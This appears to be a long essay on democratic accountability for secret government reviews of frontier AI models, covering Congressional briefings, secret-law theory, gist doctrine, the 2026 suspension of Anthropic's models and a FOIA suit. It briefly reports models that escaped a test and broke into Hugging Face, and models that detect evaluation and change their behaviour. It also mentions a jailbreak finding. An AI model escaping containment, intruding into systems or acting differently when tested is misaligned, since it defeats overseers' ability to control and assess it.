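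Voters and most legislators therefore relied on summaries of evidence that was weaker than it looked. The disagreement between agencies was probably the most useful thing to tell them, and among the safest, because Iraq would have learned very little from hearing that the Energy Department doubted the claimed purpose of some tubes. Similarly, if two government laboratories disagree about whether an AI model passed a danger threshold, officials can disclose the disagreement without describing the test.

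But access to the classified text did not guarantee an accurate picture either. A senator who read every page in 2002 would have seen the dissents, along with confident judgments that the raw intelligence didn't support. For example, much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and the CIA had not been able to interview. Finding the weaknesses required access to the underlying reports, and investigators did that work only after the war had started.

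### Where the comparison with AI fails

Restricted evidence about AI is easier for a legislature to check than reports from a foreign informant. Nobody in Washington could check for themselves what was in an Iraqi warehouse, but an AI model can often be tested again. If Congress had its own cleared technical staff and access to the model, they could repeat a capability test within weeks and see whether they got the same result. A legislature therefore has less excuse for not trying to check evidence about AI.

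Public accounts of AI risk are also likely to err in a different direction from those about Iraq. In 2002 the administration wanted to act, and the public documents made the danger look more certain than it was. With AI, a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China might prefer to make a danger look smaller. It might also exaggerate a danger to keep a useful cyber weapon for itself or to punish a company it dislikes. Legislators who remember Iraq might look mainly for missing caveats that would weaken the alarm, but with AI they should look just as hard for missing warnings.

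Congress also had a vote coming up in 2002. Senators asked for the estimate because they had to vote, and this gave them some leverage over its timing and contents. Under the present review of frontier models, officials and companies decide on each release, and Congress has no scheduled vote before which to demand the evidence.

### What legislators heard about AI

Senators were receiving classified briefings on AI before the current dispute. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* reports that Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials briefed about 70 senators on July 11. It was one of three all-senator briefings held in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The next day Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called it a "candid, wake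 up call." Voters learned that the briefing had alarmed him, but not why. Raw Story adds that many of the advances senators heard about are now obsolete, so attending a briefing doesn't keep a legislator informed for long.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave House committee staff classified briefings on their newest cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) cites an aide for the topics covered, and the aide called the meetings "proactive engagement". The next month, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to the House Homeland Security Committee. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) again relied on an aide, who would not be named. The aide told CyberScoop that the session had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced US models to federal cyber defenders. That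 may well be right, but a company selling such a model would hope for that conclusion, and the presenter chooses what a demonstration shows. Committee Democrats then asked for a classified briefing.

Legislators can easily lose a finding's caveats when they pass it on. At a public hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. According to KIRO 7, an official then explained that intelligence agencies had run the tests themselves and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The Next Web (2026) adds that nobody claims the model compromised a real system, and that this account comes from a single unnamed official.

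Finding a weakness and breaking in are very different results. Warner may have repeated Rudd accurately, Rudd may have simplified, or the official may have been playing the result down. Outsiders can't tell which, because the test report is secret. Caveats may have been lost in conversation without anyone meaning to mislead, whereas in 2002 editors removed them from a document. Warner still did voters a service by revealing that the tests took place. A short unclassified NSA statement of what the model had and hadn't done would have removed the need to guess at the rest.

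The best-known session of the year was private but not classified. On September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders brought members of Congress together with outside experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes Cotra as an investigator of the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Citing NBC News, HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator present. Nobody took minutes or testified under oath, and the only public account is what participants told reporters.

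Hinton spoke freely after the private briefing, and NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports his estimate that Congress had roughly a year left to set safeguards. The briefing probably taught some members a lot, and the privacy may have helped them ask basic questions without embarrassment. But no official or company had to explain a decision, so it was not accountability in Bovens's sense. A public hearing could have covered most of the same material while giving voters a transcript and other experts a chance to disagree.

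### Officials who know and cannot decide

Cleared officials are also supposed to check one another. In the dispute over Anthropic's models in June, the Commerce Department formally made the decision, and its testing unit, CAISI, had the technical expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Senior White House staff, cabinet secretaries and business leaders were all trying to sway the decision, and no law obliges any of them to listen to CAISI.

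Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, each can say somebody else made it, and a forum can't easily decide whom to question. Secrecy makes the problem worse by hiding who took part. CAISI is also poorly protected. In April the White House removed the researcher chosen to lead it, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Others in government who hold restricted evidence will have noticed how quickly they could be removed.

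### The letters

On August 3 five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to six senior officials about the June shutdown and the review framework under Executive Order 14409. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department acted on an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The department and Anthropic then negotiated out of public view. The senators' main argument about accountability is that Congress delegated the export-control power the department used, so the executive has to keep Congress fully informed about how it uses that power.

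The senators asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", within 30 days. This is sensible because it makes officials separate what has to stay secret from what doesn't. Their nine questions cover the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, the officials responsible, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how the government records any model changes it informally demands from a company. The senators did not request test tasks or scores. An adversary would gain almost nothing from the answers to most of the questions, and voters could use them to judge the policy.

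All five senators who signed the letter belonged to the minority party, which controlled no committee and could not issue a subpoena, so officials could ignore them with few consequences, however the letter was worded. Even the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee was asking by public letter who makes these decisions. He may have received no answer privately, or he may have wanted one on the public record.

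The deadline passed in early September. The administration may have replied privately, but it still had not released the framework on October 6, when Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two Democratic senators had written again. They asked about industry's influence on the framework, a reasonable next question since companies had commented on a draft the senators had not seen.

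Some Republicans also wanted answers, and requests from the president's own party are harder to dismiss as campaigning. In August, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the treasury secretary about models that companies have built but not released, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley wrote that "the American people deserve to know the details" of the Hugging Face incident, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

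### Reporting duties

If developers had a legal duty to report, legislators would not have to write letters asking for information. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill. He said it gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

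Cruz had a point about concentrating power in one department, given how the June decision went. He also said Congress must not legislate on AI "in a closed manner", a standard the executive's own framework would fail. The provisions Warner described in his bill would have moved evidence from companies to the government. Whether Congress and the public learned of it would have depended on what the board had to tell them.

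The annual intelligence bills contain new provisions on AI. The House Intelligence Committee approved its version in a closed session in July. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), it would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general new powers. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes measures in the Senate version on how the agencies use AI, including in decisions with potentially lethal consequences. These provisions are worthwhile, but rules on how the agencies use AI don't require the NSA to tell anyone what it learned when it tested a model for danger.

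Congress may also have asked for that without voters knowing. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has a classified annex whose schedule of spending "has the legal status of public law". Any senator may read the annex under the committee's rules. Such annexes can also carry instructions to agencies, so an outsider can't rule out a requirement to report on the benchmark. Such oversight could be quite effective while giving voters no evidence that it exists. In a 2026 statement, House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford says the secrecy of intelligence work gives his members a "heightened responsibility" to conduct oversight that people can trust. To earn that trust, they would have to let people see at least some of what they do.

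The executive branch meanwhile plans to report mainly to itself. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to examine AI risks and whether to require companies to notify the government of security breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force will submit its findings to Trump and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

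Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, so from January their committee chairs will have the power to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs and outside groups have signalled that they will look into AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among many other subjects. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This was a real political consequence, but the poll question combined visible data centres with risks that people mostly can't see, so the result doesn't show that voters were judging the secret review.

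Congress has not settled which committee should do the work. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs oppose a select panel on AI because it would take business from their own committees. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess AI incidents through its contacts in industry and intelligence, but a caucus can't compel anyone to answer. Trahan was reworking a bill to expand incident reporting. Negotiations over the annual defense bill continued. The AI measures that leaders of both parties publicly supported for it concerned chip exports.

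### Deeks and the double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that even a committee with subpoenas, cleared staff and every file it asks for would face a difficulty that older kinds of secret didn't pose. Classification already hides national security agencies' decisions inside one black box. AI adds a second inside it, because even the people who use a system often can't explain why it produced a particular result. An official can brief a committee honestly on a strike or an arrest and still be unable to say why the software picked the target.

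Deeks is concerned with whether agencies act lawfully and competently, give reasons, and answer for what they do. The public can't check this directly in national security, so it relies on surrogates: congressional committees, courts, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers. These surrogates are used to asking officials for reasons, but if the reason is inside an AI model, few of them have the technical skill they need, and they may get an answer that sounds complete but isn't. She also considers less traditional checks, such as technology companies and foreign allies, which can refuse to cooperate or ask awkward questions.

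Legislators have begun asking AI companies directly about their work for the military. In a March letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), senators asked AI developers which models they had supplied to the military and at what levels of classification. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary and seven companies about AI on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*, she said that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had disclosed only that the contracts allowed all "lawful operational use". Companies can supply the missing details, but they have no duty to voters and have an interest in keeping their customers.

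Her book is about governments using AI, but much of its argument also applies to restricted evidence from governments and companies testing frontier models. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that complete access to a model's inner workings doesn't solve this. A committee told that a model scored below the danger threshold would therefore have to ask whether the model had behaved normally during the test, and the officials giving the briefing might not know. In 2002 a determined senator could have asked to see the original reports, but for some AI findings even the original records may not settle the question.

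Deeks has suggested adapting the American rules on covert action, which require the president to approve an operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees, to the riskiest uses of AI. A similar rule for frontier models might require a named senior official to sign any decision to approve a model despite an alarming test result, and to send Congress the reasons and any dissents. This would address the problem of many hands well, because one person would have to answer for the decision. Members of Congress would still need someone able to judge whether the reasons made technical sense.

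In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI promises oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over the next year. The company also says it will work with them on tools for examining records of decisions that government agencies made with the help of AI. It argues that manual oversight can't keep up with systems that work at machine speed, and Deeks's account of overseers' limited expertise supports the point.

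OpenAI has an obvious interest in providing the credits, because it sells AI to national security agencies and the credits would introduce those agencies' overseers to its products. An inspector might then use an OpenAI tool to examine a mistake by an OpenAI model. The company has anticipated some of these concerns and says that the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible and that the oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings. Public funding for independent tools would be better, but if Congress doesn't provide it, overseers may have to choose between a supplier's help and very little help.

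The offer also covers only the government's use of AI. OpenAI points to its internal review process for the dangers of its own models, so the $5 million would do little to help a legislator check a company's claim that a new model is safe. Voters wouldn't see the results either, which will "remain available only to authorized government officials". Yet OpenAI says it will judge the initiative partly by whether the public has stronger reasons to trust the government's systems. Secret findings can give the public few such reasons unless overseers have a record that people can judge them by.

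### Colaresi on oversight and public support

In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi studied how overseers acquire that kind of record. He begins with what he calls the secrecy dilemma. Leaders can use secrecy to protect the country or to hide incompetence and abuse, and the public can't tell which while the secret lasts. People who suspect the worst may refuse to support a sound policy. A democracy could therefore be harmed either by exposing its plans or by losing public support for them.

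Colaresi's solution is oversight after the fact. If a legislature can investigate past secrets, information laws eventually open the files, and a free press can publish what it finds, then leaders know that people will probably discover an abuse later. That gives leaders a reason to behave now and the public a reason to trust them. Colaresi compared democracies by the strength of these institutions and reports that those with stronger oversight did better in international disputes and had more public support for security spending. On this evidence, a country can have strong oversight and still keep useful secrets.

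Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effect of oversight from that of other differences. Governments that people already trust may find it easier to accept strong oversight, in which case trust partly explains the oversight. Sagar is also sceptical of overseers who know the secret. Still, Colaresi's explanation fits the Iraq case fairly well. The 2004 report came too late for the vote, but voters learned from it what the agencies had got wrong, and it gave later officials a reason to be more careful with caveats.

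Retrospective reports on AI have to come much faster, because one published two years after a bad release would probably describe a product that nobody uses. A committee could instead report, a few months after each reviewed release, whether it received the files it asked for, whether any agency had dissented, and whether the government's public statements matched the classified result. If the Intelligence Committee had been able to publish even the last two findings in the week before the 2002 vote, voters would have known that the white paper left out the Air Force's objection.

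## Contesting decisions made on hidden evidence

A committee report like that would tell voters whether officials had been honest with Congress, but it would not help a hospital that officials had refused early access to a model, or a business that had lost its access overnight. They need a way to challenge the decision themselves, and the political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a democracy owes people this as well as a vote.

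### Voting and challenging

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never does. A kind master who leaves his slave alone for years still dominates him. A government dominates its citizens in the same way unless they have some control over how it uses its power.

Elections give citizens only part of that control, because they come every few years, offer bundles of policies instead of single decisions, and mostly protect people who can form a majority. Pettit therefore gives citizens two roles. They are distant authors of what the government does when they vote, and its editors when they challenge decisions that ignore their interests. A challenger is entitled to a hearing that could change the result, but not to a veto, because nobody could govern if every challenger had one.

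Pettit says that contesting a decision requires a basis, a voice and a forum. Decision-makers have to act on reasons that other people can examine, those people need a channel for their objections, and somebody impartial has to hear them. Secrecy can remove the basis even if the voice and the forum remain.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit argues that people who lose should be able to put an unwelcome decision down to tough luck rather than to someone's ill will towards them. A hospital refused early access can do this if it reads the criteria and sees that it narrowly missed them, but without an explanation it can't tell bad luck from favouritism.

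The political theorist John McCormick objects that Pettit relies too much on courts and expert bodies, which ordinary people rarely reach. The AI disputes of 2026 partly support his objection, since the challengers were a leading AI company, a software firm and a nonprofit with its own lawyers. But when a well-funded challenger forces a rule to be made public, everyone else can see it too.

### What a challenger has to know

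To contest the refusal, the hospital has to know that officials made a decision about it, what rule they applied, and why they thought the hospital didn't meet it. It also needs enough of the evidence to respond. If officials believed the hospital ran outdated servers, it could reply that it replaced them in May, but only if somebody told it that the servers were a reason for the refusal.

If the hospital can't see the rule, it can't argue that officials misapplied it or had no power to make it. If it can't see the reasons, it has to guess which argument matters, and if it can't see the evidence, it can't correct a plain factual mistake.

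Not knowing about a decision is the worst obstacle to contesting it, because American courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. This was very hard to prove because the surveillance was secret. Anyone harmed by an undisclosed official decision to allow the release of a dangerous model would face the same problem.

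### The case against secret law

Hidden rules trouble people more than hidden facts do. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to explain why in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009), written after Americans learned that Justice Department lawyers had secretly reinterpreted the laws on torture, interrogation and surveillance. The harm to democratic accountability seemed to him too obvious to need much argument. But the dislike of secret law is older than modern democracy. Kutz places Plato, Bodin and Hobbes, none of them democrats, in a tradition that treats secret law as a mark of tyranny.

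Kutz grants that a single law could be valid without being public, although a whole legal system could not be secret. His main objection to secret law is that people learn from law what kind of state they live in and where they stand in it, as well as how to act. An American who read the statute against torture while the secret opinions were in force would have understood its words correctly and still been wrong about what her government allowed.

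Kutz has a good answer to Mokrosinska's defence of rules that guide only officials. The interrogators knew their instructions, so on her account the rule could work. But Kutz can reply that the public still lost something, because people can't disown a policy carried out in their name if they have a false idea of what it is.

Hiding rules is also harder to defend than hiding facts for practical reasons. A secret fact usually concerns one target, source or flaw, and it loses its value when the source retires or the flaw is repaired. A rule applies to many cases, so hiding it also hides any future misuse. Voters can also judge most rules without technical details. For example, they can judge whether the government should give a bank early access to a model before a hospital without knowing which attacks the NSA tests for.

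The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut, because some rules reveal facts. A rule that lets agents use a particular surveillance method reveals that the method exists. Governments also hide some rules with hardly any protest. American tax officials, for example, don't disclose the formula that helps them pick returns to audit, because people who knew it would write their returns to avoid an audit. Congress protected that secrecy in a published statute, so voters know that the formula exists, who uses it and why they can't see it.

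### Laws that only work in secret

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes much further than the tax example in *Logically Private Laws* (2018), which defends laws whose existence, legitimacy, goodness and effect all depend on few people knowing about them. Such a law has to stay hidden from wrongdoers, who would otherwise get round it, and from the people it benefits, who would lose their nerve and have it repealed.

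He answers the obvious objections. Elected representatives can pass a law by proper procedures and keep quiet about it. A law can affect people who have never heard of it, as when a secret treaty keeps two hostile populations at peace. Experts can find out what the public wants without asking openly, and may understand those wants better than a crowd stirred up by a demagogue. As an example, he reports that Canadian party leaders had a little-known pact to keep the death penalty from coming back before Parliament after a horrible crime.

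The argument about wrongdoers is sound but limited, and the audit formula is a mild example of it. The argument about beneficiaries is much weaker. It assumes that officials can tell when the public is mistaken about its own interests, which is close to Sidgwick's position. MacIntosh accepts that corrupt officials could use the same secrecy to pass laws for their cronies, and relies on oversight by elected representatives and the good character of leaders to prevent this. But voters can't elect people for their good judgment about secret laws if they never see those laws. He also thinks such laws could sometimes properly cover presidential orders authorizing interrogation that most people would regard as torture, which suggests that his theory rules out very little.

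MacIntosh argues that unpublished laws can be effective, since a law can work when people merely suspect it exists. His examples are Russia and China, where nobody is quite sure what they may say about the government. This is also a fair description of domination in Pettit's sense.

These arguments do very little to justify withholding the text of the White House framework for reviewing models. The public already knows that the framework exists, so officials can't be withholding the text to stop voters from abolishing the framework. They would have to show that wrongdoers could use the text.

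### The gist

Courts have held that when the state acts on secret evidence, it may withhold its sources and details if it gives the affected person a gist, a summary full enough for them to respond to.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, decided in June 2009, the House of Lords heard appeals by three men whom the British government suspected of involvement in terrorism. The government had put them under control orders without charging them with a crime. These orders could impose curfews and restrict whom a person met. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, could see the secret evidence and argue for each man. But after reading it, the advocate generally couldn't discuss the case with him, even to ask whether he had an innocent explanation.

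The nine judges held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. The state could withhold the details and the sources, but if the open case consisted only of general assertions and the decisive evidence was secret, the hearing was unfair, however strong that evidence was. They were following a recent ruling of the European Court of Human Rights. Lord Hoffmann thought that ruling was wrong but accepted that he had to apply it. The government later dropped two of the orders rather than disclose more. A requirement to disclose the gist of the evidence can therefore force the state either to reveal some of what it wants to keep secret or to abandon its decision.

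The second leading case, *Kadi II*, concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the European Union froze in 2001 after a United Nations committee linked him to al-Qaeda. The EU Court of Justice struck down the freeze in 2008, mainly because nobody had told him the grounds. The court accepted that the authorities couldn't warn him before the first freeze, since he might have moved the money. The EU then gave him a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen.

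In July 2013 the court held that the authorities had to give Kadi at least the summary of reasons, consider his reply carefully, and prove at least one sufficiently specific reason if he went to court. They could withhold evidence from him on security grounds, but not from the judges. The judges would then consider whether he could be given a summary of that evidence and, if not, whether his inability to answer it made it less convincing. The court found most of the reasons specific enough to answer, but the authorities had produced nothing to support them against Kadi's denials, so he won.

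The British rule is stricter because the state loses if it doesn't give the person the gist of the case against them. Under *Kadi II*, a court may still consider evidence that the person can't answer, but it gives that evidence less weight.

### From a suspect to a voter

Neither case gives voters a right to a gist, because the judges were protecting particular people against severe restrictions. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend an automatic right to a gist even to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. A voter's general interest in AI policy is a weaker claim than his, so it plainly wouldn't qualify either.

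A gist is also more useful to a suspect than to voters, because a suspect knows where he was on a certain day and can say so. Most voters have no comparable knowledge of a model's test results. The state can also tell a suspect something in confidence, or at least limit who hears it, whereas it can't tell voters anything without also telling foreign intelligence services.

But some voters do have relevant knowledge. A security researcher who learns that a model found "serious" flaws in a kind of software can test other models on similar software and report whether the result is unusual. She gives the public facts that the officials didn't have or didn't look for, roughly as the suspect does for his advocate. So the standard can apply here even though the legal right doesn't. A government that wants voters to accept a decision should tell them enough for a competent outsider to say what would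 show the decision was wrong. General assertions fail that standard, just as they failed in the House of Lords. Voters can also use the reasoning of *Kadi II* and give less weight to official claims that nobody outside the government can answer.

A developer or a customer is much closer to Kadi's position. American courts have recognised a similar right for companies. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply, but not to see the classified evidence.

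### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to let any foreign national, including those on its own staff, use them without a licence. The company couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a related case, gives the deadline for complying as ninety minutes.

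Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export bureau tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

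Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter did mention a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The two reports are compatible, because Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence that it existed.

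Voters got their account of the facts from people with a stake in the dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. By the company's account, the method amounted to little more than giving the model a particular body of code and telling it to fix the flaws. The company said that a demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

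David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. On this account, the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

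A gist could have helped outsiders choose between these accounts. Officials could have said how serious the flaws were, whether a government laboratory had reproduced the result, and whether rival models had failed the same test. An attacker would have learned little from this, since Anthropic had already described the method in public.

The rule was easier to contest than the facts, but only because somebody leaked the letter. Bloomberg published it on June 16, and lawyers soon found problems. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries but restricted foreigners from every country. It also argues that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, because the user receives answers but never the model itself, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as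 a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein found the government's legal theory plausible on its face, but he too thought it far from clear that remote use counts as an export.

| What a challenger needs | Anthropic | Its customers | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | By letter | When access ended | From Anthropic's statement |
| The rule | Cited in the letter | From the leaked letter | From the leaked letter |
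| The reasons | A general danger, and a jailbreak described orally | Rival public accounts | Rival public accounts |
| The evidence | A demonstration, and a report it believed was the basis | Nothing from the government | Nothing from the government |
| A remedy | Negotiation, a licence, or a narrow lawsuit | A narrow lawsuit | Their representatives, and requests for records |

The lawsuits were narrow because Congress had limited the grounds for them. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*, exempts most export-control decisions from the federal rules that require public notice and let courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, observes that far more agencies now work on national security than when Congress first wrote exceptions for military and foreign affairs into those rules, so the old exceptions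 may now cover much more of government. A company can still argue that officials violated the constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. But in a 2022 case about a Chinese textile maker on an export blacklist, the appeals court in Washington stressed that claims of exceeding powers rarely succeed. Moloney (2025) finds that the blacklist decisions are often slow, lacking in transparency and subject to limited judicial review.

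Anthropic complied and negotiated. On June 26 Lutnick let it restore some access for "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. Negotiation worked fairly quickly for Anthropic, but it produced no public finding on whether the danger had been real or what the company had changed.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The company makes software for lawyers and lost access because it employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. On June 23 it asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web reported. A week later it regained access and dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No court ruled on the order. American courts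 sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling, but only if someone continues the case.

Congress got slightly further. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department for its legal authority, the factual basis for the military risk, and its technical evaluation. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't have to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing unit. That answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, in which CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

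The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said, a month of public comment would have given foreign agencies a month to use it. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* similarly argues that keeping such capabilities from adversaries has to come before a company's profits. But the need for speed only justifies delaying the explanation. The EU court took the same view in Kadi's case, ruling that the authorities could first freeze his assets without warning but then had to give him reasons.

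The lack of a general standard made suspicion worse. The letter named two products, and the institute notes that it wouldn't have covered a more capable successor that Anthropic's staff might already be using. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Officials may have acted purely on the evidence, but the decision still fails Pettit's tough luck standard because Anthropic and its customers had no good way to tell whether it was motivated by security or by a grudge.

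The order also affects companies that never received a letter. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Pettit's point about the kind master applies here, since officials can change what people do just by holding a power in reserve, and people have no way to appeal against that threat.

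### The suit for the framework

Congress exempted export decisions from those procedural rules but not from the Freedom of Information Act, although the export statute separately protects licensing information. The act lets anyone request a federal agency's records without showing a personal injury, and the agency has to justify any refusal under one of nine exemptions. This is probably the most useful right in American law for a voter who wants to contest a secret rule, but it doesn't entitle the voter to a hearing on the decision.

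On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies, including Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. It asked for the text of the review framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. Protect Democracy (2026) requested an index of anything withheld and, for documents the agencies could release only in part, an estimate of how much they couldn't release.

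Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Two other agencies didn't say whether they would expedite the request, and the fourth wanted it submitted another way. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to produce the records or justify withholding them by September 30. It argued that each model review applies rules that nobody can examine in time to matter.

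The nonprofit left the classified benchmark and the threshold out of its request, and pointed out that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking. It also gave a practical reason for disclosure. In August OpenAI and two outside groups had published detailed accounts of how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but safety researchers working on that failure couldn't know whether the government's review tested for it. The chief executive of Legion, a customer that had abandoned its own case, supported the request in Rothrock (2026), *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*.

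The first records, 132 pages from the White House science office, arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all of the pages were redacted. They showed very little except that two senior science officials had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

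The government gave its main answer on October 30. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, withheld every page, and said that it couldn't separate out any part for release. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by a small blog called Bot Mutiny. The blog was summarising the government's letter and index, which the plaintiff had posted, and The Information separately reported the refusal.

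| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

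Voters still learned from the refusal that the framework is only seven pages long. They also learned that, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling companies which partners could have early access to a model, so some choices came before the finished rule. The government identified the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A draft is an unusual record to cite for a working programme's legal basis, and the index lists no final legal opinion.

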